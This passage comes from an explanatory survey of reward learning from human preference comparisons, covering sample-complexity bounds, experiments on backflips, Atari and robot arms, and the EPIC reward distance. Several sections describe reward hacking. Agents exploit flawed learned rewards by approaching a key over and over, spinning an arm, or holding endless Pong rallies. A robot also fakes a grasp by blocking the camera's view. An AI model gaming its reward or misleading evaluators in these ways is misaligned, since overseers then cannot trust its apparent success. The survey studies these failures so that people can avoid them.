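Users often need only a correct ranking of the options, in which case the size of the reward's error matters less. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that determine how many comparisons a correct ranking takes. The margin is the difference in true reward between two options, and a fitted reward can misorder them only if its error is larger than the margin. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in later use. For a linear reward, it is essentially the variance of the feature differences in the worst-covered direction, which in the driving example is distance to the road edge. If each option has its own separate score, connectivity is zero whenever the options fall into two groups with no comparisons between them.

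For any positive number k, the bound on accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \Pr(|\text{margin}|\ge k)\ -\ \frac{D\cdot \text{complexity}}{k^2\cdot \text{connectivity}}$$

where D is a constant, and complexity rises with the range of reward functions the program considers and falls as comparisons accumulate. The first term is the share of test pairs that are at least k apart, and the second is a penalty for errors in the fit. Halving all the margins means halving k to keep the first term the same, which makes the penalty four times as large.

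Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity and margins on real data. They trained linear rewards on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of language-model responses, and tested all four rewards on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The reward trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. Training on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity to the test, gave 78% despite the smallest margins. The other two datasets, which focus on safety, had much lower connectivity and gave 74% and 75%, but the one that gave 75% had only about a quarter of the other's connectivity. With just four datasets, this is modest evidence that connectivity predicts accuracy.

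Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common way of making comparisons for language models, in which N responses are generated and the best is paired with one of the rest. A larger N widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because the preferred responses all come from the top of the range. Pukdee et al. recommend a large N when labels are scarce. That may not suit a user who will answer only a few hundred questions, because somebody first has to find the best response, and a person who does this by comparing two at a time needs N − 1 comparisons.

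### Three options instead of two

Some facts about preferences can't be learned from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards that vary from one judgment to the next, because different people are judging or because one person's tastes shift. It assumes that the options' rewards follow a joint normal distribution with unknown averages and correlations. A positive correlation between two options means that whoever likes one more than usual also tends to like the other more than usual.

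If all the averages are equal, every option beats every other 50% of the time whatever the correlations are, so the win rates contain no information about the correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove more generally that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same win rates. For three options, this is because the model has four unknown numbers, ignoring changes that affect no choice, but there are only three win rates, one for each pair.

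Asking people to pick the best of three solves this. In a classic example, passengers choose between a blue bus and two red buses from different companies. Suppose half prefer blue to red, and those who prefer red are evenly split between the companies. Each bus then beats each other bus 50% of the time. From these win rates, the Bradley-Terry model's extension to three options predicts that each bus gets a third of the passengers, but the blue bus gets half and each red bus a quarter. Three-way choices add two numbers to the three pairwise win rates, giving five numbers for four unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these five determine the averages and correlations uniquely. The same holds for any larger number of options.

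Correlations of this kind don't arise for one user with stable tastes. They matter when a company pools answers from many users to predict a new user's tastes from a few answers. The negative result also applies only to win rates. If the data show that the same person answered all three pairs with the same tastes in mind, those answers together form a ranking, and rankings contain the missing information.

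### Eight trajectories or thousands of comparisons

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) derive a much smaller number in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how to learn the weight people give to values such as comfort and sustainability. They prove that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover a linear reward with p features exactly, which means eight trajectories for seven features.

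The proof assumes that the person gives the exact Bradley-Terry probability y of preferring one trajectory to the other, rather than just naming the better one. The reward difference is then log(y/(1 − y)), so an answer of 0.88 means a difference of about 2. Seven such answers linking eight trajectories give seven equations for seven weights, which have exactly one solution if the feature differences are linearly independent.

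With ordinary answers, the program would have to estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly. For a true difference of 2, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 950 answers, or nearly 6,700 for all seven pairs. This assumes that the person answers each time without remembering earlier answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating the graded answers with ratings, but people use rating scales inconsistently, a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid.

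They also give two reasons why far more than p + 1 comparisons are needed in practice, even with graded answers. People usually don't know whether the reward is linear in the features, or how to pick trajectories that satisfy the condition. Their experiments used graded synthetic labels, with 7,000 comparisons for choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network and 10,000 for a simulated firefighter. The route rewards were linear in three features, and the program recovered them almost perfectly. The firefighter's rewards followed more complicated rules, and the learned versions ordered more than 98% of test pairs correctly. The researchers chose these dataset sizes in advance, so the results don't show whether fewer comparisons would also have been enough.

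In a later step, the program used simulated drivers' routes instead of comparisons to infer how much they cared about each value. One driver gave sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still led to nearly identical routes, because driving on faster roads in this network also used less fuel. In a city where driving on faster roads used more fuel, the same error could lead to different routes.

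### Knowing when to stop

A user can't rely on the error bound to decide when to stop answering comparisons, because it depends on an unspecified constant and on features that may be incomplete. Some programs stop asking when more answers would be unlikely to improve the decision. *APRICOT* (2024), a system that plans tasks around a user's preferences, makes a plan for each set of preferences the user might have. It stops asking when one plan's expected shortfall across all the possibilities is below a threshold, even if the weights are still uncertain. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. Its robot calculates a high-confidence limit on how far it falls short of the best behaviour.

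Stopping once the required confidence is reached may save only a modest share of comparisons. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) tests such a stopping rule for finding the best of several alternatives. Across the test scenarios, the rule saved 8% to 24% of comparisons on average. It ended 28% to 70% of runs early, and the rest used up their budget without reaching the required confidence.

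All of these rules rely on the program's model of the person. If that model is missing an important feature, the program can become confident in the wrong reward and stop.

### A driving test for the learned reward

Another approach is to test the finished system. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short test that a robot can pass only if its behaviour is right by the person's standards. In one version, the robot answers preference comparisons. The proof assumes that the person knows their own reward function, that this function and the robot's reward function are linear in the same features, and that the robot always acts optimally for its own reward.

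Let w′ be the robot's weights. For every situation, take an action a that is best for the person and an action b that isn't, and let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the total features expected after each if the robot then behaves as the person wants. If

$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(a)-\Phi(b)\big)>0$$

holds in every case, everything the robot might do is also optimal for the person. The inequality has to be strict, because a robot whose weights are all zero would be indifferent between all actions and could do anything. Each inequality cuts away part of the space of possible weights, and many of them are redundant, so the test needs questions only for the rest.

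In one small grid world, the person's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks that the robot prefers going to the goal over continuing to wander, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ordinary squares over crossing water.

Most people can't write down their reward, so Brown and colleagues also build tests from a person's own comparisons. They drop redundant questions and those where the estimated reward difference is small, then check whether the robot's answers match the person's. They tried this on the simulated car from the 2017 driving study, using synthetic answers. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly as acceptable or not, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons collected. Collecting more than 50 comparisons helped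 little. In a pilot study with human answers, accuracy was 72%.

The robot's test has only six questions, but the person still has to answer dozens of questions before anyone can write it. As with held-out accuracy, those answers also have to be different from the ones used to train the robot.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can verify a robot across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. But the robot must answer each question with its complete behaviour in a specially constructed environment, and the person must know their own reward exactly.

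Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. They point out that a neural network can learn complex features, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behaviour and ask for help. Without such a check, a robot could pass the test while ignoring something the person cares about, if that feature is missing from both the learned reward and the test.

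## A simulated robot's backflip from 900 comparisons

The driving studies and the theory of linear rewards both start from a list of features. Christiano and colleagues didn't use one, and 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. Later researchers have mostly tried to get similar results with fewer comparisons.

### Training the reward and the agent together

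The agent begins with random movements. The program cuts 1.5-second clips from them and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip or answers "tie", which counts as half a vote for each, or "can't tell", and the program then discards the pair. Three neural networks each fit a reward to their own random sample of the answers by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, and the learned reward is the average of the three. Meanwhile the agent practises to increase this reward, and its new behaviour provides new clips to compare.

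A quarter of the comparisons show the agent's random movements at the start of training. Comparisons then become less frequent, falling to about half the initial rate after 2 million frames of practice. This schedule gives the agent a usable reward early on and still leaves some comparisons for behaviour that it can't produce until later.

To choose the questions, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks disagree most. If their estimates of the chance that the person prefers clip A are 90%, 50% and 10%, the pair is a good candidate. If all three estimates are 50%, as they are for identical clips, the pair scores zero. The rule therefore doesn't favour identical clips, whereas volume removal can. But three networks give only a rough estimate of the uncertainty that remains after the person's answers, and Christiano and colleagues call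 the rule a crude approximation.

### Benchmarks with a hidden reward

Most of the experiments used standard tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid this function from the agent and used it to score the agent's behaviour. Contractors compared clips according to short instructions. For Hopper's standard task, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which its centre was higher.

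The "intention" in these tests was therefore a formula that the researchers had described in a sentence or two. The tests measure how much of a known goal an agent learns from human answers and acts on. They can't show whether comparisons capture something the person could not have written down. Most of the hidden rewards were also simple. Christiano and colleagues describe them as quadratic, and mostly linear, functions of distances, positions and velocities.

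The researchers changed the tasks in two ways before the tests. They stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the goal without any comparison. They also removed the penalty for large motor forces, which people can't see in a clip. Removing the penalty is reasonable for a benchmark, but a real user may well care about things a clip doesn't show, such as wear on the motors.

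The near match with the hidden reward after 700 human comparisons comes from a single run per task, while the other curves average five runs. One of the authors answered the questions for two of the eight tasks. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, so 700 human answers were as useful as 350 to 700 error-free answers.

Human answers worked better than synthetic ones on one task, in which contractors judged a four-legged robot. They were told to put standing upright first, and this guided the agent more effectively than the hidden reward's small bonus for staying upright. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which made it easier to learn from. If so, a high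 score does not mean that the learned reward is an accurate copy of the hidden one.

### Mixed results in Atari

The researchers also tried seven Atari video games, with the score blanked out so that the network couldn't read it. The reward network took four successive screen images as input. Contractors played each game for five minutes, then gave 5,500 answers per game, taking three to five seconds for each.

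In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic answers matched or nearly matched agents trained on the real score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic answers improved a lot but never matched those trained on the real score. Training on human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic answers. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

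In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the contractors' comparisons beat one trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns the reward for overtaking. The contractors preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking. This departure from the scoring rule helped in Enduro, but later Atari experiments show that such departures can't be relied on to help.

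### What 900 answers taught

Nobody had a reward function for the backflip, so the result could not be scored against one. The researchers made the 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour, and the evidence of success is a video in which Hopper flips, lands upright and flips again. In the same way, they used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars. The Enduro agent did so for much of the time but had trouble when the background changed.

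These tests are closer to what a user would want from the method, since the goal existed only in someone's head. They are also harder to interpret, because the people who made the comparisons had also designed the method and judged the outcome.

OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), says that the backflipping robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of behaviour, so the authors judged about 1% of what the robot did, and the reward networks had to predict the reward for the rest.

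Each of Hopper's three networks has about 5,000 adjustable numbers, far more than 900 answers could determine. But many different reward functions can produce a backflip. The post includes one that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and two other quantities. It also produces backflips, though less elegant ones. With the 900 answers, training only had to find one of the many rewards that lead to a good flip, which is much easier than measuring everything the researchers would have liked or disliked in a robot's movements.

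OpenAI also reports a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators preferred those clips, and the agent learned to produce more of them. The researchers solved this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Collecting more of the same mistaken preferences would have strengthened the error.

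### When to ask and what to ask

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 synthetic answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. Choosing questions by disagreement did not clearly help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Showing clips instead of single frames greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to get the same results.

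The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In one version, the program collected all its comparisons at the beginning and never updated the reward afterwards. A Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, because the reward had captured only part of the game. The result was extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

The likely reason is the same gap in coverage that leaves a driving feature's weight uncertain. Early clips come from an agent that can barely play, so they contain many missed balls and few winning shots. The comparisons therefore give plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good, and an endless rally earns a perfect score under the learned reward. If people keep comparing clips during training, they see these rallies and can prefer clips in which the agent scores.

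### Reward hacking in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked for this problem in nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They applied the relearning test to the reward from the best run in each game, after 6,800 comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, new agents trained on the finished reward did much worse than agents trained alongside a changing one. Their learned reward kept rising while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward function overvalued, which is called reward hacking. Training on the finished reward did not produce significantly better results than training on a changing one in any of the nine games.

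Part of the problem is that each answer applies to a whole clip of 25 steps and doesn't identify which step deserved the credit. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards followed the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit badly timed rewards. For example, if a reward network gave credit for approaching a key instead of picking it up, an agent could collect reward indefinitely by repeatedly approaching the key and backing away. Answers also don't record how much better one clip is, so scores of 10 and 11 produce the same answer as scores of 10 and 100.

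When contractors provided the answers, the results were similar to those with synthetic answers in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were mistakes, but in Ibarz and colleagues' tests that much noise did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

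The poor Pong and Breakout scores therefore came mainly from sincere answers. Hitting the ball is a good sign in almost any clip from a beginner, but it stops indicating good play once the agent can hit the ball without playing well.

Ibarz and colleagues also added recordings of an expert playing three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate these before the comparisons began. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with the recordings gave better results than 6,800 without them, and across the games the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress because they never reached anything interesting for people to compare.

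The program also generated comparisons without a person, by pairing clips from the agent's early play with clips from the expert's recordings and labeling the expert's as better. This helped in the three games that require the most exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had played poorly.

### A backflip from 50 answers

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. They reduced the number of comparisons needed by making more use of the agent's own experience, without demonstrations or data from other tasks.

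Before anyone answers a question, the agent explores by itself for 10,000 steps. For each state s, it receives a reward of log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖, where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state it has visited. States unlike any earlier ones bring the highest reward, so the agent learns to move in varied ways, and the first clips show more than random twitching. Later, whenever the learned reward changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience and trains on it again. The method of Christiano and colleagues had to discard old experience because its rewards were out of date.

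The authors again gave the human answers, spending at most an hour per behaviour. Besides the backflip, they used 50 comparisons to make a cart swing a pole around and 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a front leg. They could choose which leg it waved, which is some evidence that the answers controlled the result. Going from 900 answers to 50 is a large reduction, but the two backflips are only roughly comparable, because nobody scored them on a common scale and the agents used different learning algorithms.

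Lee and colleagues also found that a simulated walker trained on its benchmark's official reward reached top scores while using only one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both. In this case, the comparisons expressed what people want more accurately than the official reward did. Most studies in this field measure success by official rewards, and this result counts against doing so.

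The savings were smaller on benchmarks. With 1,400 synthetic answers, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Robot arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, used 2,500 to 50,000 answers. Choosing questions by uncertainty beat random choice for the four-legged robot and most of the harder arm tasks, but made little difference for the simpler robots and arm tasks.

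### Answers borrowed from earlier tasks

It is impractical to ask a user 50,000 questions to teach a robot to open a drawer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out that a robot usually has several tasks to learn, and that a reward for opening windows has a lot in common with one for opening doors. They therefore train the reward network on many earlier tasks before the user answers any questions.

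Their method uses meta-learning, which means training a network so that it will learn new tasks quickly. Let ψ be the network's starting weights, Dᵢ the comparisons from earlier task i, and L the Bradley-Terry loss. The program looks for

$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\ D_i\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets contains the weights after one small correction, of size α, towards the answers for task i. The program therefore searches for weights from which a single correction gives a good reward for any of the old tasks, rather than weights that suit all of them at once. When a user gives new answers, the program starts again from ψ and corrects it with all the answers collected so far.

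With synthetic answers, this method solved almost all of six new arm tasks using a twentieth of PEBBLE's original budgets, or 200 to 2,500 comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh then used real answers, with far smaller budgets:

| New task | Human answers | Synthetic comparisons from earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a target | 36 | 64,000 |
| Reach a target with a simple arm | 48 | 48,000 |
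| Close a window | 64 | 1,500,000 |
| Close a door | 100 | 1,500,000 |

A program generated the earlier comparisons from known rewards, so they took no human time. They can also be reused for any number of later tasks. But most of the information in the learned reward came from them. For the point and the simple arm, the earlier tasks differed from the new one only in where the target was, so the user's 36 or 48 answers had to convey little more than the target's two coordinates. By the count for linear rewards, that is plenty for two unknowns.

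One expert user gave the answers in the table. Three other people, all familiar with robot learning, tried the simple arm, and Hejna and Sadigh's method beat PEBBLE for all three. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward. With so few answers, mistakes are unlikely to average out.

The method did less well on a physical robot arm, even with 200 to 2,000 synthetic answers per task. When the arm had to reach a point, it stopped about 6 cm away on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. Success meant stopping within 2.5 cm. The agents had learned in simulation, so some of this error may come from differences between the simulator and the real arm. Hejna and Sadigh also expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

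### Clips that people can tell apart

The human tests also exposed a weakness in choosing questions by disagreement. Many of the chosen pairs looked identical to the person answering, such as two clips where the arm's joints differed by a few degrees, because the three networks' predictions can differ widely even when nobody can see a difference between the clips. The problem doesn't appear with synthetic answers, because a program can always compute which of two almost equal rewards is higher. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions and, for the door and window tasks, chose half the pairs at random.

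*SENIOR* (2025) favours pairs of clips with clearly different motion when selecting what people compare. It also steers the agent's exploration towards the kinds of states that people have preferred. It did well on six simulated and four real robot tasks.

A learner can also only request comparisons of behaviour that an agent has already produced. The driving program could construct a revealing traffic situation, but a program teaching a backflip can't show half a backflip until the robot manages one. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) addresses this problem for linear rewards. Its program draws a random reward from those that still fit the human answers, trains an agent on it, and pairs the resulting behaviour with the previous agent's. From a batch of such pairs, it selects for human comparison those whose feature differences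 are least covered so far. The method provably approaches the best possible behaviour, and in experiments it was competitive with training on the true reward while using few comparisons. It saves human time but needs more computing time, because each random reward requires a new round of agent training.

### Starting from a guess at the reward

Several recent methods begin with a reward that somebody or something else has supplied. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to it:

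$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a))$$

Here r₀ is the initial guess at the reward for state s and action a, and r′ is a neural network that learns from comparisons. The guess can be a simple formula, such as the negative sum of the distances from the robot's hand to the object and from the object to its goal. It can also be code that the language model GPT-5 writes from a task description, or a reward learned from 50 demonstrations.

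In simulated tests with synthetic answers, all three kinds of guess did much better than PEBBLE with the same number of comparisons. GPT-5's rewards worked best for the arm tasks, but for walking they were slower than the simple formula. Keeping the guess separate from the correction also helped. On a button-pressing task, a network that learned first from demonstrations and then from comparisons succeeded 20% of the time, while the same demonstration reward with a separate correction succeeded every time.

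Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step and scale the guess to a standard deviation of 1. Comparisons can therefore fix ordinary errors but can't fully cancel an extreme value in the guess. The researchers found the method robust even when the guess was reversed. Still, a user whose wishes differ sharply from the guess in some rare situation may be unable to correct it fully, however many comparisons they make.

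*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) takes its first guess at each preference from a model trained to match pictures with captions. Given a description such as "open the door", the model scores each camera image by how well it fits the words, and the program uses these scores to label pairs of clips. The program then compares each label with the prediction of the reward network it is training. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if they disagree extremely. Pairs in between may go to an "oracle", which can be a person or a larger AI model, and the oracle's answers also improve the image model.

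This cut the number of answers needed from the oracle by 50% to 80% on eight arm tasks compared with PEBBLE. Using an image model that had already learned a related task saved more, and in the best case 2,500 answers did as well as 25,000. The reward network still trained on 30,000 labelled pairs per task, and the image model labelled those the oracle did not. Without any oracle answers, the image model's rewards were too noisy to solve the tasks.

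A caption like "open the door" describes what most people mean by the task, but not whether a particular user wants the door opened slowly or only halfway. In these experiments success meant an open door, so Ghosh and colleagues' result that fewer human comparisons are needed applies to the shared part of the goal. The program would still have to learn personal wishes from the user's own answers, and it might never show the user the pairs that would reveal them, because it passes on only pairs whose labels it has marked as uncertain.

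*SPEAR* (2026) replaces the user with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The model answers all the comparisons and also writes a temporary reward to get the agent started. The program predicts which pairs the model will be able to tell apart and asks only about those. The robot's reward then reflects how the model interprets the task description, so it matches the user's intention only as far as the description and that interpretation do.

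## Robot arms whose learned rewards predict preferences but fail at the task

In the backflip and Atari experiments, people usually kept comparing new clips while the agent practised, so their answers could correct a reward that was going wrong. To study what happens without that correction, Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons first, fitted a neural reward to them, froze it and trained an agent on it. Some of these rewards predicted more than 95% of new answers correctly but still produced agents that rarely did the task.

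### Three arm tasks and error-free answers

In the reaching task, a simulated two-joint arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in the scratching task, it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known reward function, which the researchers used to generate synthetic labels and score the trained agents.

The trajectories varied in quality because they came from an expert agent, trained on the true reward, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. Labelling every possible pair gave 780 comparisons for 40 trajectories, 7,140 for 120 and 52,326 for 324. These totals overstate how much information the answers contain. If nobody makes mistakes, about 160 well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort 40 trajectories from worst to best, and the other 620 answers follow from that order.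 Sorting 324 trajectories takes about 2,300. The smallest set therefore contains roughly what a very careful user could convey in a few hundred answers.

The table gives held-out accuracy, measured on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, followed by the trained agent's success rate.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
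| Reaching | 94%, 4% | 96%, 5% | 97%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89%, 6% | 96%, 44% | 98%, 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 87%, 0% | 92%, 0% | 93%, 1% | 97% |

More comparisons helped a great deal on the feeding task but hardly at all on the scratching task. Predicting preferences accurately did not reliably lead to success. Two learned rewards were each 96% accurate, but the agent trained with one fed the person only 44% of the time, and the arm trained with the other reached its target only 5% of the time.

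An agent can also fail because its own training went badly. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the failing agent and an expert trained on the true reward. In the reaching task with the largest set, the failing agent averaged 45 under the learned reward and the expert averaged 3.4. Under the true reward, they averaged −43 and −5.6. The learned reward also ranked the failing agent above the expert in the other eight combinations of task and set size. The agents therefore failed because the learned rewards were wrong, not because they had optimised them poorly.

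### A spoon behind the head and a spinning arm

The feeding reward's inputs include the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. Let d be this difference along the head's front-to-back axis, so that d is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. A correct reward should rise as the spoon approaches the mouth from either side, as −|d| does. But in most of the training trajectories the spoon approaches from the front, where −|d| equals d, and the network learned something close to d.

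With the spoon 30 cm in front of the mouth, the correct and learned versions both give −0.3, and at the mouth both give 0. With the spoon 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct version gives −0.2 but the learned one gives +0.2, so the agent moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Held-out accuracy didn't reveal the error because most of the held-out trajectories also came from the front.

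Tien and colleagues found the cause with gradient saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes at each step when one input rises slightly. In a correct feeding reward, the effect of d should change from positive to negative once the spoon passes the mouth, but in the learned reward it stayed positive. This differs from the example of the large red box, where an irrelevant feature replaced the relevant one. Distance to the mouth is relevant to feeding, but the network learned the wrong relationship between it and the reward.

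In the reaching task, the problem was an irrelevant feature, joint speed. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and a penalty for using the motors. The network's inputs also included the speed of each joint, and high speed went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on ordinary trajectories. For example, the learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target.

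An agent can move far faster than anything in the clips people compared. Suppose the learned reward gives 10 for reaching the target and mistakenly adds 0.1 for each unit of speed. At a speed of 5, the mistake adds 0.5, which rarely changes which clip scores higher. At a speed of 200, it adds 20, so spinning earns more than reaching the target. The trained agent folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could.

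The scratching agent's reward combined both errors by using signed distance and giving positive weight to the commands for the arm's last two joints. The robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in circles.

### What made the failures better or worse

The agent did much better at reaching when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs from the reward, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. This is good evidence that the reaching task itself could be learned from comparisons. The same change did not help with feeding, because the signed distance is a relevant feature. It also requires the user to know which features are irrelevant.

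The researchers then removed information about the food from the inputs to the learned feeding reward. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward also lacked this information but succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information caused the failure by making the learned reward worse.

With the food information included, the reward in this experiment gave 97% success, compared with 60% in the table. A larger network probably explains the difference, since feeding with 52,326 comparisons was the only case in which success rose steadily with network size. The feeding failure could therefore be avoided, though doing so took tens of thousands of comparisons. Larger networks did not always help. In the reaching task, a somewhat larger network improved performance, but a still larger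 one did worse than the smallest, and with 780 comparisons extra size reduced performance.

Tien and colleagues also tested noisy answers by simulating a user who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, one who pays more attention to the end of a clip, one who skips pairs when both clips are bad, and one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Held-out accuracy stayed high, but the agents performed much worse. The Bradley-Terry user mislabelled only about 3% of pairs, yet adding more of this user's comparisons appeared to make the results worse. Similar error rates did not seriously harm performance in most of the Atari games, where the comparisons continued during training.

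In the scratching task, a motion counts only if the tool touches the itch, moves a minimum distance from its last point of contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to determine this, but using more comparisons, a larger network or fewer irrelevant inputs did not produce a working agent. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input showing whether the robot had just completed a scratch, a larger gain than 50,000 comparisons had produced.

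The results were better for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was 97% accurate on comparisons outside the training set but still scored a slow agent above the expert. With 7,140, it scored the expert and the agent trained on it about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the expert far higher, 816 to 191. The agent trained on this last reward still ran badly, but the reward correctly ranked it below the expert, so the fault was in the agent's training. A simple goal that can be read directly from the network's inputs is evidently much easier to learn, though even here 780 error-free comparisons were too few.

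### EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to compare a learned reward with the true one without training an agent. The measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, neither of which affects which behaviour is best. Potential shaping gives the agent a bonus for entering a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves.

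For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ(s) is the bonus attached to a state and γ is the discount on future rewards. EPIC cancels this by replacing the reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. A larger bonus at s′ raises the first term and lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by the same amount. The distance between two rewards is then

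$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their adjusted values over a chosen collection of moves. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rise and fall in proportion, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The distance between the feeding rewards d and −|d| depends on which moves go into the collection. If every spoon position is in front of the mouth, the two rewards are identical and their distance is 0. If the positions are spread evenly over both sides, the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71. If they are all behind the mouth, the distance is 1.

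Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distance from the true reward on two sets of states, those in the comparisons and those that an agent visited while training on the learned reward:

| Learned reward | States in the comparisons | States visited in training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Smaller network | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Noisy answers, feeding | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Error-free answers, feeding | 0.17 | 0.13 |

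On the states in the comparisons, the larger network looks better than the smaller one, and noisy answers look better than error-free ones. On the states visited in training, both rankings reverse. The larger network's EPIC distance of 0.71 on those states means that its reward was essentially unrelated to the true one there. The network comparison is more convincing because the differences between noisy and error-free answers are small. The effect of hiding the food information showed up in the EPIC distances on both sets of states. Even on the states in the comparisons, the reward that lacked this information was 0.68 from the true reward, against 0.17 for the reward that had it.

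Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true reward limits how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the learned one. The limit contains a factor K, which grows when the agent makes moves that are rare in the collection used to measure the distance. If the agent makes moves missing from that collection, there is no finite K and no guarantee. One example is a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a false goal behind a wall. Its distance from the true reward is only 0.017 on moves from random exploration but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert moves, and agents trained on it do very badly. In the same maze, a reward learned from synthetic comparisons was close to the true reward on all three collections tested, and agents trained on it did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

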